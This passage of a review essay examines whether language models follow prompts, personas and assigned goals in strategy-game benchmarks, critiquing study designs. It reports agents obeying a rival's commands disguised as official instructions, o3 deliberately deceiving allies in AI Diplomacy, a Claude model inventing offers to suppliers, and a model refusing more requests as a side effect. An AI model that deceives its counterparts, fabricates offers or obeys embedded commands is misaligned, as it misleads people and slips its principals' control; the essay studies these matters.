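The last change was to leave out the orders from earlier turns, which Duffy and colleagues had noticed influenced the models' new ones. Success clearly improved. A model may imitate past orders even though they are not instructions. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026), which proposes a reporting standard for experiments of this kind, cites a much larger effect of history. When researchers replaced rounds of an 80-round record with invented cooperative ones, one model's rate of cooperation rose from 6.9% to 97.4%.

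Results from replaying one phase are a poor basis for deciding whether to remove the history from whole matches. Past orders show who attacked whom, and a player without them may trust a neighbor who has already attacked twice. Any harm from that would appear in later turns, which the replays don't reach.

### Whether invalid orders show disobedience

In Duffy and colleagues' benchmark, the game engine rejected 6% to 14% of orders. These orders broke the rules in the prompt, so in a literal sense they were failures to follow instructions. At a 10% rejection rate, a power with ten units loses one order per turn on average. The evidence suggests that most of these failures come from confusion.

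Most models gave more invalid orders as they gained units, but this would happen even at a constant error rate, because more units require more orders. However, Duffy and colleagues report that the share of successful orders falls as the prompt gets longer. OpenAI's o3 and o3-pro made almost no additional errors with more units, so their error rate per order must have fallen. Difficulty keeping track of units would depend on how many there are, while disobedience would not obviously do so.

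*Finding the Move Is Not Winning the Game* (2026) allows a more direct comparison, using a benchmark built on xiangqi, or Chinese chess. It reports how often models lost a game through an invalid move or a missing command, with the board in view and with a restricted view. Mistral Large 3 lost 1.1% of its games this way with the board in view and 93.8% with the restricted view. For Claude Opus 4.7, the figures were 0% and 1.1%. The rules are the same in both conditions, so Mistral's losses are hard to attribute to unwillingness to follow them. Qwen 3.7 Max showed the opposite pattern, losing 25.5% of its games this way with the board in view and 3.4% with the restricted view.

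*Age of LLM* is a war game with diplomacy in which players can't see most enemy units. Ricci (2026) found that about 58% of illegal actions in the game came from mistaken beliefs about the board, and therefore treats the rate of illegal actions as a measure of how well a model keeps track of the game.

Some invalid actions are formatting errors, and others break the rules of the game. In *LLM CHESS* (2025), 62.1% of mistakes were replies in which the software could not find a valid action, and 37.9% were illegal moves. The mix depends on the game. *MINDGAMES* (2026) found mostly formatting errors in Colonel Blotto, where players divide troops among battlefields, and mostly rule violations in the word game Codenames. A single invalid-order rate for Diplomacy combines both kinds of error, although a better parser could fix only the formatting errors.

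Two small models in *Legal Is Not Good* (2026), which tests models on a newly invented strategy game, came closest to open disobedience. About 98% of their free-text decisions were malformed or illegal. Even after the researchers stated in the prompt that a player can't train a unit in an occupied city, attempts to do so made up 75% of one model's invalid moves and 43% of the other's. When software restricted the models to legal moves, they played worse than a program that chose among those moves at random. The models seem to have had little understanding of the game, so their rule-breaking probably wasn't deliberate. The result also shows that a low rate of invalid orders doesn't imply good play.

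The Diplomacy harness gives the model a list of possible orders that includes supports for its own units but not for other powers' units. A model that has promised to support an ally must therefore work out a difficult order for itself, and a mistake in that order can look like a broken promise.

### Persuasion by a named method

Duffy and colleagues also used replays to study negotiation. They built a position in Spring 1920 in which every other power regarded Turkey as an enemy. They then prompted Turkey to improve these relationships in one phase of talks, using one of five methods: reason, sincere apology, lying, an appeal to empathy or an appeal to fairness. (The paper's appendix lists the persuading power as France.) DeepSeek-R1, GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro took turns as Turkey, with 20 trials for each method, while Mistral-Small played all the other powers. An attempt succeeded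 if another power raised its rating of Turkey from "enemy" by any amount.

Lying and apology worked markedly better than the other methods, though lies succeeded only 11% of the time. Reason, empathy and fairness succeeded so rarely that their confidence intervals overlapped zero. Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 were the best persuaders, and GPT-4.1 mini achieved no significant shift with any of these five methods.

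The paper reports no check that the persuader used its assigned method. The differences between methods suggest that the instruction changed the messages in some way, because a persuader that ignored it should have done about equally well each time, but they don't show that the messages used the assigned method. A model told to use reason may have argued weakly, or flattered its rivals without arguing at all, and either would count as a failure of reason as a persuasion method.

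Li and colleagues checked whether their rewritten Werewolf messages showed the requested style of politeness and kept their original meaning. Two researchers who did not know which style had been requested both recognized it in 84% of 49 messages. But they agreed that the original meaning had survived in only 63% of the messages, and in only 8% of those written in an indirect style. Assigning a style can also change the content, so it is hard to know which of the two caused an effect.

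Another problem is the wording of the persuasion prompt. The version for reason, which the appendix prints in full, told the persuader to turn the other powers either toward itself or against one another. If Turkey had convinced Russia to attack Austria, it would have followed this instruction, but the score counted only ratings of Turkey. The ratings also don't show what the powers would do next, since a rival that now considers Turkey "unfriendly" instead of an enemy may still invade.

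Duffy and colleagues suggest that Mistral-Small may be easier to sway with deception or authentic regret than with argument. "Authentic" overstates it, because the persuader was instructed to apologize, and the result covers only one small target model. The six rivals in each trial were copies of that model reacting to the same Turkey, so their responses are not independent evidence.

The players also obeyed the rival's commands 31% of the time when those commands were disguised as official instructions. This is a problem of what *IH-Benchmark* (2026) calls instruction hierarchy, which concerns whose instruction prevails when several conflict. It is distinct from failing to follow instructions.

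The Diplomacy harness puts rivals' messages in the same prompt as the rules, which makes it hard for a model to rank instructions by their source. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026) explains that current approaches assign authority by message type, with system instructions ranked first, then the user's, then tool outputs. All instructions within one message therefore have equal authority, and a model has to recognize from the content alone that a command comes from an opponent. A very compliant model could score well on instruction-following tests and still be easy for a rival to take over. The prompts didn't tell Mistral-Small to resist or obey such commands, so the experiment doesn't show whether a short warning would have prevented the problem.

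### Opposite personas in Ludo

*LUDOBENCH* (Jain and Kumar, 2026) reverses the design of Critical State Analysis by using many positions and asking for one decision in each. Ludo is a race game without negotiation in which each player rolls a die to move four pieces around a board. A piece that lands on an opponent's usually sends it back to the start. The benchmark has 480 positions, most of which force a choice, such as between capturing a piece and moving to a square that is safe from capture. Six models played each position without a persona and with each of four persona prompts: aggressive, greedy (get your own pieces home), safe and unforgiving.

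Most persona instructions had weak effects. On a scale where 1 means that behavior fully matches the persona, most scores were between 0.3 and 0.5. The two strong results were 0.93 for the small Qwen-2.5-7B under the aggressive persona and 0.83 for Qwen-Plus under the greedy one. The share of captures in positions that offered a capture or a safe square shows what went wrong:

| Model | No persona | Aggressive | Safe |
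|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 66% | 84% | 88% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 61% | 71% | 63% |
| Qwen-Plus | 42% | 15% | 40% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 34% | 14% | 11% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 29% | 19% | 9% |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 10% | 20% | 15% |

Averaged over the six models, the capture rate was 37% under the aggressive persona and 38% under the safe one. Haiku captured more often under every persona, including the one that told it to protect its pieces, so the presence of a persona seems to have mattered more than its content. Gemma and Scout captured less under every persona, so both would have looked obedient if Jain and Kumar had tested only the safe one.

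The same persona could also have opposite effects in different kinds of position. When told to be aggressive, Qwen-Plus captured less often if the alternative was moving to a safe square, but its capture rate rose from 20% to 93% if the alternative was bringing a piece home.

These results don't prove that the models disregarded their personas, because every prompt also included the line "Choose the BEST legal move to win", which can conflict with a persona. A search program used as a strong player captured in 98% of the positions in the table, so a model that put winning first had good reason to ignore an instruction to play safely.

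Some models may also have been unable to comply. The prompts didn't list the legal moves, so a model had to calculate where each piece would land, and Qwen-2.5-7B chose illegal moves about 40% of the time. In positions where no other move obviously competed with a capture, Gemma captured only 16% of the time under the aggressive persona, compared with 45% for random play. Each percentage in the table is based on at most 40 positions, and the paper gives no confidence intervals.

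Jain and Kumar also showed the models identical boards with and without a sentence about an opponent's earlier capture. Qwen-Plus changed its move in 33% of these pairs and DeepSeek-Chat in 20%, compared with 0% to 6% for the other models. Jain and Kumar attribute the changes to the added sentence. But in Li and colleagues' Werewolf replays, which also used DeepSeek-Chat, 14.2% of votes changed with nothing altered. The figures aren't directly comparable, because randomness has more chances to build up over a day of Werewolf than in one Ludo move. Still, without repeats of the unchanged Ludo prompt, some of DeepSeek-Chat's 20% could be noise.

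For Diplomacy, the main lesson is to test opposite instructions from the same position. Replaying a single decision can show, with less computation than a longer game, whether "be cautious" and "be aggressive" shift a model's choices in different directions. Persona experiments in longer games can then show whether the model stays in character.

### Rules, estimates and decisions in poker

When a model departs from an instruction, its final move rarely shows where the error occurred. *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (Wang, 2026) uses Texas Hold'em poker to separate the steps leading to that move. The players don't negotiate, but a program can estimate the right action for every decision.

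The rule compares two numbers. Equity is the player's estimated chance of winning the hand. Pot odds are the price of staying in divided by the size of the pot after paying it, so a player who must add 10 chips to a pot of 50 has pot odds of 10/60, or 0.167. The rule is:

- fold if equity < pot odds
- raise if equity > pot odds + 0.05
- otherwise call (match the bet)

In the main diagnostic, the model wrote down its equity, its pot odds, the rule and its decision before it acted. In one case, Claude Haiku 4.5 estimated its equity at 0.42 against pot odds of 0.167. The rule required a raise, but the model decided to call because it considered the hand marginal.

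The models' actions nearly always matched their stated decisions. The two differed in 0.7% of cases for Haiku 4.5, 1.4% for DeepSeek-Reasoner and 1.8% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. When Wang had software infer the decision from the models' free-form reasoning, the apparent disagreement was 26.4% for Haiku and 22.0% for Gemini. The software often mistook an option that the model had mentioned and rejected for its decision. Researchers who compare Diplomacy messages with orders could make the same mistake.

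Of the 653 errors by Haiku that Wang could classify, 37.8% began with a poor estimate of equity and 28.8% were close calls. In the remaining 33.4%, the model stated reasonable numbers and the correct rule but made a decision that contradicted them. All but one of these 218 decisions were too cautious. If Haiku simply struggled to compare two numbers, it should have erred in both directions. Such contradictions made up only 8.4% of DeepSeek-Reasoner's errors, so the tendency varies between models.

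Wang then told Haiku to apply the rule mechanically, even with a hand that looked weak. Contradictions fell from 13.9% of decisions to 6.8%. This is fairly good evidence of steerability, because the model already had the rule and changed how strictly it applied it. The target is zero, so the miscalibration is 6.8/13.9, or 0.49.

In another test, Wang added a rule to the prompt without asking for written steps, and this didn't reliably bring play closer to the reference. Agreement rose from 53.1% to 54.6% for Haiku and fell from 55.9% to 49.3% for Gemini. This version of the rule allowed the model to "call or raise" whenever equity exceeded the pot odds, but the reference often required a raise, so a model could follow its prompt exactly by calling and still lose points. A prompt that assigned a tight, aggressive persona also made little difference to Haiku's agreement with the reference (55.5%),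 but that score doesn't measure how tightly or aggressively the model played.

The same breakdown would work for a replayed Diplomacy phase. Before giving its orders, the model could list the centers each unit can reach, restate the advice about holding and state its decision. If a unit held even though the model had listed an undefended center next to it, the model probably disregarded the advice. If the center was missing from the list, the model probably overlooked it. Wang cautions that asking for written steps may change how a model decides, so the experimenter would also need replays without the written steps.

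## Assigned personalities, interests and ways of reasoning

When a prompt assigns a character or a goal, the model has to work out which moves follow from it. This extra step may be why the Ludo personas in *LUDOBENCH* had such weak effects on single moves. Experiments in longer games give some idea of where models fail at this step.

### Personas in PERIL

PERIL is a game modeled on Risk, in which players place armies, attack neighboring regions and try to occupy the whole map. Licato, Steinle and Hollis (2025) used it to test persona prompts in *Do Persona-Infused LLMs Affect Performance in a Strategic Reasoning Game?* Before each game, the model set weights for a list of simple rules, such as attacking with at least twice the defender's units. During play, a program rather than the model chose the moves. It scored every legal move by those weights and picked one at random, favoring moves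 with higher scores.

The researchers sampled 175,000 short character descriptions from Persona Hub, a collection of a billion machine-written personas. GPT-4o mini rated each on five scales, including strategic thinking, military experience and willingness to take risks. An algorithm then chose 50 personas that differed as much as possible on these ratings. They ranged from a retired CIA officer to a young child laughing at a street performer.

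Licato and colleagues converted each persona into rule weights in two ways. In the direct method, the model read the persona and the list of rules, then gave each rule a weight from 0 to 100, with 5 as the default. In the questionnaire method, the model responded to statements in character without seeing how its answers would affect play, and a fixed key converted the answers into weights. For example, agreeing with "I prefer to spread my influence to less contested or peripheral regions" raised the weights of rules that place units near weak players or away from enemies.

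For each method, the 50 personas played two runs of 1,225 two-player games. The table shows how strongly the ratings of each persona correlated with its final playing strength when GPT-4o set the weights:

| Rated trait | Questionnaire, two runs | Direct weights, two runs |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic thinker | 0.49, 0.40 | 0.08, 0.05 |
| Military experience | 0.41, 0.44 | 0.12, 0.03 |
| Likely to play PERIL well | 0.41, 0.39 | 0.11, 0.02 |
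| Risk taker | 0.14, 0.07 | 0.09, 0.02 |

In the first questionnaire run, a geopolitical strategist ranked first and the young child last. The top five also included a college football player and a person afraid of throwing things away, so the ranking only loosely matches intuition. Mistral Small and Llama 4 Maverick showed broadly similar patterns, while the small Llama 3 produced significant correlations in only some runs.

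Licato and colleagues conclude that a persona prompt alone may change a model's style of writing without substantially changing its decisions. Their rankings, however, suggest that the personas did change how the players performed, but in ways unrelated to the traits that GPT-4o mini had rated. The order of the direct players correlated at 0.524 between the two runs, compared with 0.278 for the questionnaire players. Such a stable order would be very unlikely if all the direct personas had led to the same play.

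The questionnaire method also leaves less for the model to work out. GPT-4 drafted the questionnaire and the researchers edited it, so how a cautious answer translates into play depends on their key. As printed in the paper, the formula raises a rule's weight from 5 to 52.5 for complete agreement but lowers it only to 4.9 for complete disagreement. Unless that is a misprint, a persona could add habits but hardly remove any. The questionnaire made GPT-4o's weights more consistent on 14 of 15 pairs of opposing rules, but the other three models were usually more consistent with the direct method.

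As with the poker persona, a score for good play doesn't show whether the model stayed in character. The paper's appendix comes closer to showing this by correlating the traits with the weights of individual rules. But the weights stayed fixed throughout each game, so the experiment can't show whether a model would abandon its character under pressure.

### Greedy and obstructive negotiators

An assigned goal is easier to check if the researcher states it as a number. *Cooperation, Competition, and Maliciousness* (Abdelnabi, Gomaa and colleagues, 2023) adapts an exercise for teaching negotiation in which six parties discuss a construction project. The parties must settle five issues, with 720 possible deals. Each party has a secret score sheet, with a maximum of 100 points, and a minimum score it may accept. After 24 turns of discussion, the party that wants to build the project proposes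 a final deal. The deal passes if it meets the minimums of at least five parties, including the proposer and the party that controls the funding.

In one version, a company called Eventix wants to build a coastal sports zone in Aberdeen. Suppose it proposes a £1.5 billion grant, some offshore buildings, precautions for wildlife, £200 million for neighboring cities and equal hiring of union and non-union workers. Four of the score sheets give these totals for that deal, and for the same deal with all the buildings onshore:

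| Party | Minimum | Some offshore buildings | All onshore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eventix | 55 | 64 | 56 |
| Ministry of Culture and Sport | 65 | 76 | 70 |
| Neighboring cities | 31 | 48 | 54 |
| Green Alliance | 50 | 47 | 70 |

Moving the buildings onshore wins over the Green Alliance but leaves Eventix only one point above its minimum. A cooperative Eventix should accept the change, while a greedy one should resist it.

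The default prompt tells each party that any deal above its minimum is better than none. A greedy party's prompt tells it to get the highest score it can while still reaching an agreement. An obstructive party does best if the talks fail, and its prompt suggests isolating another party by pushing for deals the other party will oppose. Some versions name the party to isolate. No prompt says which deals to propose, and none of the roles requires lying.

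Abdelnabi and colleagues scored each party's proposals using that party's own score sheet and the average score across all six parties. With GPT-4, both scores changed as the assigned roles implied. The tested party's proposals earned it the least when it was cooperative. When it was greedy, it asked for more but still left the others fairly well off. When it was obstructive, its proposals gave it a high score but the group a low average.

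GPT-3.5 did not show this pattern. It also proposed deals below its own minimum 19% of the time, compared with 1.4% for GPT-4, and made errors in basic sums in its transcripts. It may therefore have been unable to calculate what its role required.

The researchers also checked whether GPT-4's general opinions overrode its assigned interests. Eventix, whose score sheet rewards weak environmental protection, voted for strong protection less often than the environmental party did, and the environmental party almost never voted for weak measures. Both often chose the intermediate option, as expected of parties instructed to compromise.

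### Rerunning the negotiations

In February 2026, Carrasco Pollo, Kapetangeorgis and colleagues repeated the experiments with GPT-4o mini and Qwen2.5-72B in *[Re] Benchmarking LLM Capabilities in Negotiation through Scoreable Games*. They confirmed the main behavioral finding that a greedy environmental party secured a higher score for itself, and that a party scored lower when an obstructive rival's prompt named it as the target.

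The effects on the whole group were much less consistent. The table gives the share of games that ended in an acceptable deal, with the GPT-4 figures coming from the original experiments:

| Unusual instructions | GPT-4 | GPT-4o mini | Qwen2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81% | 55% | 85% |
| Environmental party greedy | 57% | 80% | 95% |
| Project leader greedy | 27% | 45% | 50% |
| Two allies of the leader greedy | 65% | 95% | 75% |
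| Everyone greedy | 26% | 50% | 15% |
| One obstructive party, free choice of target | 63% | 90% | 85% |
| One obstructive party, named target | 58% | 70% | 85% |

A greedy leader reduced agreement for all three models. A greedy environmental party reduced it for GPT-4 but increased it for the other two. With about 20 games per cell, some of these differences may be chance. Fisher's exact test gives p ≈ 0.18 for both GPT-4's fall from 81% to 57% and GPT-4o mini's rise from 55% to 80%. GPT-4o mini's rise from 55% to 95% with two greedy allies is less likely to be chance (p = 0.008), although it is one of many comparisons.

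An earlier reproduction helps explain why the group's success is a poor measure of each party's obedience. In *Reproducibility Study of Cooperation, Competition, and Maliciousness*, García, Hájková and colleagues (2025) let the leader propose a final deal without hearing from anyone. GPT-4o mini found an acceptable deal in 80% to 90% of these games, compared with 80% after full discussions. The leader's prompt describes the issues in enough detail to guess what most parties need. The other parties don't vote, because the software counts them as agreeing whenever a deal meets their minimum.

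A greedy party can therefore affect the outcome only by changing the leader's proposal. If the leader ignores that party, the group may reach a deal whether or not the party followed its instructions. The scores of the party's own proposals are better evidence of whether it did.

Carrasco Pollo and colleagues also found that rankings of models depend on the scenario. Mistral-Small reached acceptable deals in 80% of base games but in none in another scenario, where GPT-4o mini did so in 55%. Two distilled DeepSeek-R1 models, which are smaller models trained on R1's output, reached 90% and 95% on the base game, so it leaves little room to tell stronger models apart. A simple program that adjusted its demands in random order reached acceptable deals in 63% of base games, more than GPT-4o mini did.

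Some apparent disobedience came from the software that ran the games. The prompts forbid parties to reveal their scores, and Abdelnabi and colleagues reported that GPT-3.5 revealed them in 25% of its answers. Both reproductions found that when a model left out the markers around its public answer, the software showed the model's private notes to everyone, so a formatting mistake would look like a broken secrecy rule. Carrasco Pollo and colleagues attribute most of the leaks in their own runs to this problem.

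They also found that the original evaluation script lowered the leader's minimum by 10 points in every game, although under the prompt's rules the leader earned a 10-point bonus only for unanimous deals. A lower minimum makes more deals acceptable and can inflate success rates.

### Prescribed steps of reasoning

The negotiation prompts also included instructions on how to reason. Before answering, a model might have to score earlier deals, infer what the other parties wanted, draft three candidate deals and plan its next turn. In the experiments of Abdelnabi and colleagues, GPT-4 reached an acceptable deal in 25% of games without any of these steps and in 15% with all of them. It did best, at 81%, with a prompt that left out scoring earlier deals and drafting candidates. When the prompt included those two steps, the agents tended to choose deals that scored well for themselves.

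The same combination of steps didn't suit every model. Carrasco Pollo and colleagues tried all 16 combinations of the four steps. Qwen2.5-72B succeeded in 80% to 95% of games with every combination, while GPT-4o mini ranged from 5% to 65% and did best with none of the steps. The measured gap between the two models could therefore be 20 or 85 points, depending on the prompt.

García and colleagues found almost the opposite for GPT-4o mini. It succeeded in 30% of games without the steps and in 70% to 80% with various combinations of them. The original prompts for these variations were unavailable, so both teams had to reconstruct them, and differences in wording may explain the conflicting results. García and colleagues also ran only ten games per prompt, so the 30% represents three successes.

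These success rates don't show whether the models followed the steps. A model could list other parties' preferences as instructed and then ignore the list, or it could improve because writing anything let it calculate more. Researchers would have to read the private notes and check whether the model used them in its final proposal.

### An oracle for one player in Warring States Diplomacy

A June 2026 experiment gave a player a much looser guide to thinking. In *Symbolic Reasoning Frameworks Trigger Memory-Mediated Ecosystem Dynamics in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Chan (2026) had seven Claude Opus 4.6 agents play a variant of Diplomacy set in ancient China. A state wins by holding 14 of the map's 27 supply centers, or by holding the most after 20 rounds.

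Each agent had a persona based on historical sources. Qin, for instance, followed Legalism, a philosophy of strict state control, and was strong in attack but bad at keeping allies' trust. Yan was Confucian, good at defense and inclined to be passive. The personas stayed the same throughout, so the experiment doesn't show what effect they had.

Only the prompt for Han, the weakest state, varied. The control version asked Han to reflect on threats, possible allies and important territory before giving orders. Another version presented a randomly drawn passage from the *I Ching*, an ancient Chinese book of divination, and told Han to base its orders on its interpretation of the passage. A third did the same with three Tarot cards, each labeled with a posture such as "retreat" or "hold". The last used the *I Ching* format with scrambled commentary.

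Chan ran 61 games in total, of which 41 compared these four prompts:

| Han's prompt | Games | Yan won | Qin won | Chu won | Qi won | Another state won | Draw |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 11 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| *I Ching* | 10 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Tarot | 10 | 3 | 5 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Scrambled | 10 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 5 | 2 | 1 |

Han never won, and its chances of survival didn't differ detectably between prompts. The distribution of winners did differ (p ≈ 0.001). Chan interprets this as small changes in one agent's reasoning spreading to the other six through memory and interaction.

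That p-value is valid only if the games were independent, and they weren't. After each game, every agent wrote down lessons, and up to eight of them appeared in its prompts in later games. Each row of the table comes from one such chain of games. An early victory for Qi could have shaped the lessons of all seven agents and made further victories for Qi more likely, whatever Han's prompt contained. The experiment therefore has closer to one independent observation per prompt than ten.

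Chan acknowledges this problem, and other data in the paper suggest it is serious. In four *I Ching* campaigns, the share of games in which Chu broke into Qin's home territory ranged from 40% to 100%. When Chan compared games at the same point in a campaign, the *I Ching* and control prompts led to similar numbers of these invasions (4 with the *I Ching* prompt and 5 with the control prompt in the first ten games).

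In ten of the remaining 20 games, Han saw the *I Ching* only during play, and in the other ten it used the book only to reflect between games. Five of the first ten and six of the second ended in stalemate, compared with none in the full *I Ching* and control campaigns. Chan calls this the strongest statistical result in the dataset, but it has the same weakness as the earlier results because each version ran as a single campaign.

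There is better evidence on whether Han followed its oracle, and it suggests that Han discussed the advice without acting on it. Han mentioned the *I Ching* passage in 77% of its orders and the Tarot cards in 82%, but neither the theme of the passage (p = 0.95) nor the posture on the cards (p = 0.69) predicted what Han did. Since the draws were random, a tendency to follow them should have appeared as a match between the advice and the orders.

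Han gave more hold orders in the Tarot games (61.2%) than in the control games (44.3%). To test whether the cards caused this directly, Chan took 40 saved positions and asked for Han's orders eight times under each of three prompts, without any memories. The rate of hold orders no longer differed detectably (p = 0.45). Tarot changed the choice of orders slightly more than random variation did, while the *I Ching* had no clear effect. Both made the reasoning about a third longer. The extra caution in the full games therefore probably came from Han's memories, the positions it reached or differences between campaigns unrelated to the cards.

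### Why researchers scramble the text

Adding a paragraph of advice to a prompt also makes the prompt longer and may lead the model to think for longer before it moves. A scrambled control separates these effects from those of the paragraph's meaning by keeping the same words in the same place but shuffling their order.

The experimenter then compares play under a prompt with the original paragraph, a prompt with the scrambled version and a prompt with neither. If both paragraphs change play by the same amount in the same direction, the meaning of the sentences probably wasn't responsible. If only the original changes play, the meaning probably matters.

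A prompt can still influence a model after its words are shuffled. A scrambled version of the aggressive Diplomacy prompt from Duffy and colleagues would still contain "conquistadors", and that word alone might make a model attack more. An unrelated passage of the same length would be a stricter comparison.

Chan's scrambled prompt kept much of its meaning. It retained the title of each *I Ching* passage by design, including suggestive ones such as "Peace". The program also shuffled words by splitting the text at spaces, which Classical Chinese doesn't use, so many of the Chinese passages stayed intact, and Claude can read them. A configuration error left the text out of the first six games with the supposedly coherent *I Ching* prompt. In those games, Han received only a number and a line diagram and supplied the meaning from its training, so some scrambled prompts contained more readable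 advice than some of the originals.

Nonsense text may also have its own effect on a model. Han's written reasoning averaged 633 characters per order with the scrambled prompt, twice as long as with the control prompt, perhaps because it included attempts to interpret the commentary. The scrambled games produced neither the control pattern of winners nor the *I Ching* pattern, so the comparison doesn't show what the meaning of the text contributed. Repeating the control campaign several times from an empty memory would show how much the winners vary when the prompt stays the same.

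### Steering a model from the inside

Researchers can also alter a model's behavior without adding text. In *Persona Vectors in Games* (March 2026), Sun and Zhang did this with Qwen 2.5-7B, a small open model, by changing its activations, the numbers it calculates internally as it processes text.

To find a direction for altruism, they collected responses to 50 moral dilemmas under prompts that encouraged either generosity or selfishness. They recorded the activations at layer 20 of the model's 28 layers and averaged the differences between generous and selfish responses. The result is a vector, x, which they added to the activations while the model played:

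steered activation = original activation + βx

A positive β pushes toward altruism, a negative β pushes away from it, and zero leaves the model unchanged.

In the Dictator Game, a player receives $100 and decides how much to give to someone who has no say. The unsteered model gave $15 on average, and with β = 3 it gave up to $55. Negative steering reduced offers slightly down to β = −2, but stronger negative steering raised them again. Extreme settings also made responses less coherent, and the model occasionally switched between English and Chinese.

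The model's actions didn't always match what it wrote. In a game about compensating someone for a past loss, GPT-4.1 mini's ratings of the model's altruism tripled between β = 0 and β = 5, but the payment rose by only 50%.

Sun and Zhang found a larger gap between the model's explanations and its actions with a second steering vector, for forgiveness. In the Trust Game, a player sends money to a partner, the amount triples, and the partner decides how much to return. After an earlier betrayal, stronger steering toward forgiveness made the model's explanations sound more forgiving but reduced the amount it sent. A model judge that read only the explanations would have rated the steering as successful. The steered model often proposed sending around $30 as a careful way to rebuild confidence, while the unsteered model focused more on the possible gains from investing.

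The same could happen with a persona prompt in Diplomacy. A model told to play "a loyal friend of Italy" might write warmer messages while moving its armies toward Venice, so a test of the persona has to measure its orders as well as its messages.

Activation steering also helps test whether a model failed to comply because it lacked the ability. The game prompt contained no added advice about giving, so the increase from $15 to $55 can't have come from new facts or a demand in the prompt. It shows that the model was able to give more than it normally did. If a prompt asking for generosity had failed where the steering vector succeeded, lack of ability would be a poor explanation. But steering with a vector doesn't measure instruction following, because the researchers changed the model directly.

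The vector can also be used to measure how prompts affect the model's activations. Prompts that encouraged altruism moved the activations along the vector, while prompts that encouraged selfishness left them close to where they were without any prompt. The model may have been selfish by default, or selfishness may not be the opposite of altruism inside the network. A similar measurement in Diplomacy could show whether a persona prompt changed the model internally even when its orders stayed the same.

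That would go well beyond the existing evidence, which comes from one small model in short games, mostly with a single decision. Sun and Zhang also used GPT-4.1 mini to select the examples for the vectors and to judge the results, so its biases could affect both. The method requires access to a model's internal activations, so outside researchers can't normally apply it to closed models such as Claude or GPT.

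## Roles and goals that call for deceit or force

Developers train chat models to be honest and peaceful, but many strategy games reward lying and conquest. In these games, the goal in a model's prompt may conflict with the behavior it learned in training.

### Claude Opus 4's refusal to betray

In June 2025, Every streamed AI Diplomacy, a showcase of seven-power matches with players drawn from a pool of 18 models. The company wanted to know whether models designed as faithful assistants would keep their word when competing or lie to get ahead.

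OpenAI's o3 lied during a match in which it led a "stop Germany coalition" against Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was playing Germany and looked likely to win. According to Every's newsletter, o3 was secretly protecting Germany from elimination, then changed course at the last moment and took the victory. Firstpost reports that o3 wrote in its private diary that it had misled Germany and was prepared to "exploit German collapse", which is useful evidence that the deception was intentional. On another occasion, o3 persuaded Claude to abandon its alliance with Gemini by promising a four-way draw, then eliminated Claude.

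Every wrote in a launch announcement that Claude Opus 4 "refused to betray anyone—even when losing". The people promoting the showcase picked these stories, and newer models have since replaced the models that played, so the stories are more useful for raising the question than for answering it.

Whether Opus 4 failed to follow instructions depends partly on what its prompt said about lying. Since Every wanted to see which models would lie of their own accord, the prompt presumably left the choice open. In that case, a model did not disobey the prompt by keeping its promises. If the prompt had ordered it to deceive, refusing to lie would have been a failure to follow instructions, even if Anthropic had trained the model to refuse.

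Winning requires attacking another power, but it doesn't require betraying one. In the prompts that the team published later that year, the goal is 18 centers, and a power that takes every unowned center and none from its rivals ends up with only 15, or 16 if it is Russia. It can take the rest by invading a neighbor to whom it has promised nothing, so an honest model can pursue the goal, although it will miss some opportunities. Every also describes Claude as often choosing peace over victory, which conflicts with the goal whatever the prompt said about lying.

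If Opus 4 refused on principle, its training overrode its prompt. Tests of later Claude models give this reading some support. Philosophy Bench consists of 100 ethical dilemmas in everyday settings, such as a sales executive demanding confidential customer data. The Decoder's *Same prompt, different morals* reported in May 2026 that, on this benchmark, Claude Opus 4.7 complied with only 24% of requests that would have violated a moral duty, and Claude models tended to refuse a task rather than lie. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which describes how the model should behave, calls for standards of honesty "substantially higher" than people usually expect of one another.

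In the same benchmark, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro changed its answers the most when the system prompt told it to favor duties or to favor outcomes. It also refused more requests after either instruction, an unrequested side effect.

Other evidence doesn't fit a fixed rule against betrayal. In July 2026, Inc. Russia described a contest by the company Andon Labs in which models ran competing vending machines on the same street. Over six runs, Claude Opus 5 broke 11 agreements with its rivals, compared with two for GPT-5.6 Sol and one for Kimi K3. Opus 5 also invented cheaper offers to push down its suppliers' prices. It is a much later model than Opus 4, but Claude Sonnet 4, from the same generation as Opus 4, regularly misled its rivals in the simulated nuclear crises described below.

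The refusal may therefore have come as much from the setting as from the model. Duffy, who built the showcase, wrote in a forum comment that the harness changed models' behavior dramatically and that each model handled it differently. The power being played also affected some models more than others.

Replaying one position with different prompts could help to show whether a model keeps its promises on principle or from lack of skill. One prompt would say nothing about lying, a second would permit it, and a third would point out which betrayal would win the game. If the model still kept its promise after reading the third, it can't simply have overlooked the opportunity.

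### When the goal matches the habit

A game can also reward the peaceful behavior that training encourages. Mukobi, Erlebach and colleagues (2023), in *Welfare Diplomacy*, changed the rules so that nobody wins by reaching 18 centers. The game lasts a fixed number of years, and each winter every power earns points:

welfare points for the year = supply centers owned − units on the board

Each player tries to collect as many points as possible. A power with six centers and six units earns no points for the year, while one with six centers and two units earns four. Each unit lowers its owner's score by one point for every year it exists, so disbanding units raises the score as long as the neighbors don't take advantage.

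Mukobi and colleagues proved that general disarmament can be stable in a simplified version of the game. Every player captures one unowned center, and all disband their units in an agreed year. Nobody gains by breaking the deal, because the others would respond by seizing the cheater's centers. The one exception is a deal to disarm two years before the final year, because a cheater could then capture enough undefended centers before the others had time to retaliate. Everyone earns more the earlier they disarm.

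The experiments used six models, including GPT-4, Claude 2.0 and Llama 2, with copies of one model playing all seven powers for ten years. The researchers ran five games per model and combined the results into a group score:

group score = (u₁ × u₂ × … × u₇)^(1/7)

Here u is a power's average number of welfare points per year. Because the formula multiplies the powers' results, a single power with no points reduces the score to zero, and a group can't score well by enriching only a few members. GPT-4 had the highest score, and Claude 2.0 also did better than random play. Many of the other models did no better than random play, so the paper's finding of high welfare applies only to the strongest models of the time.

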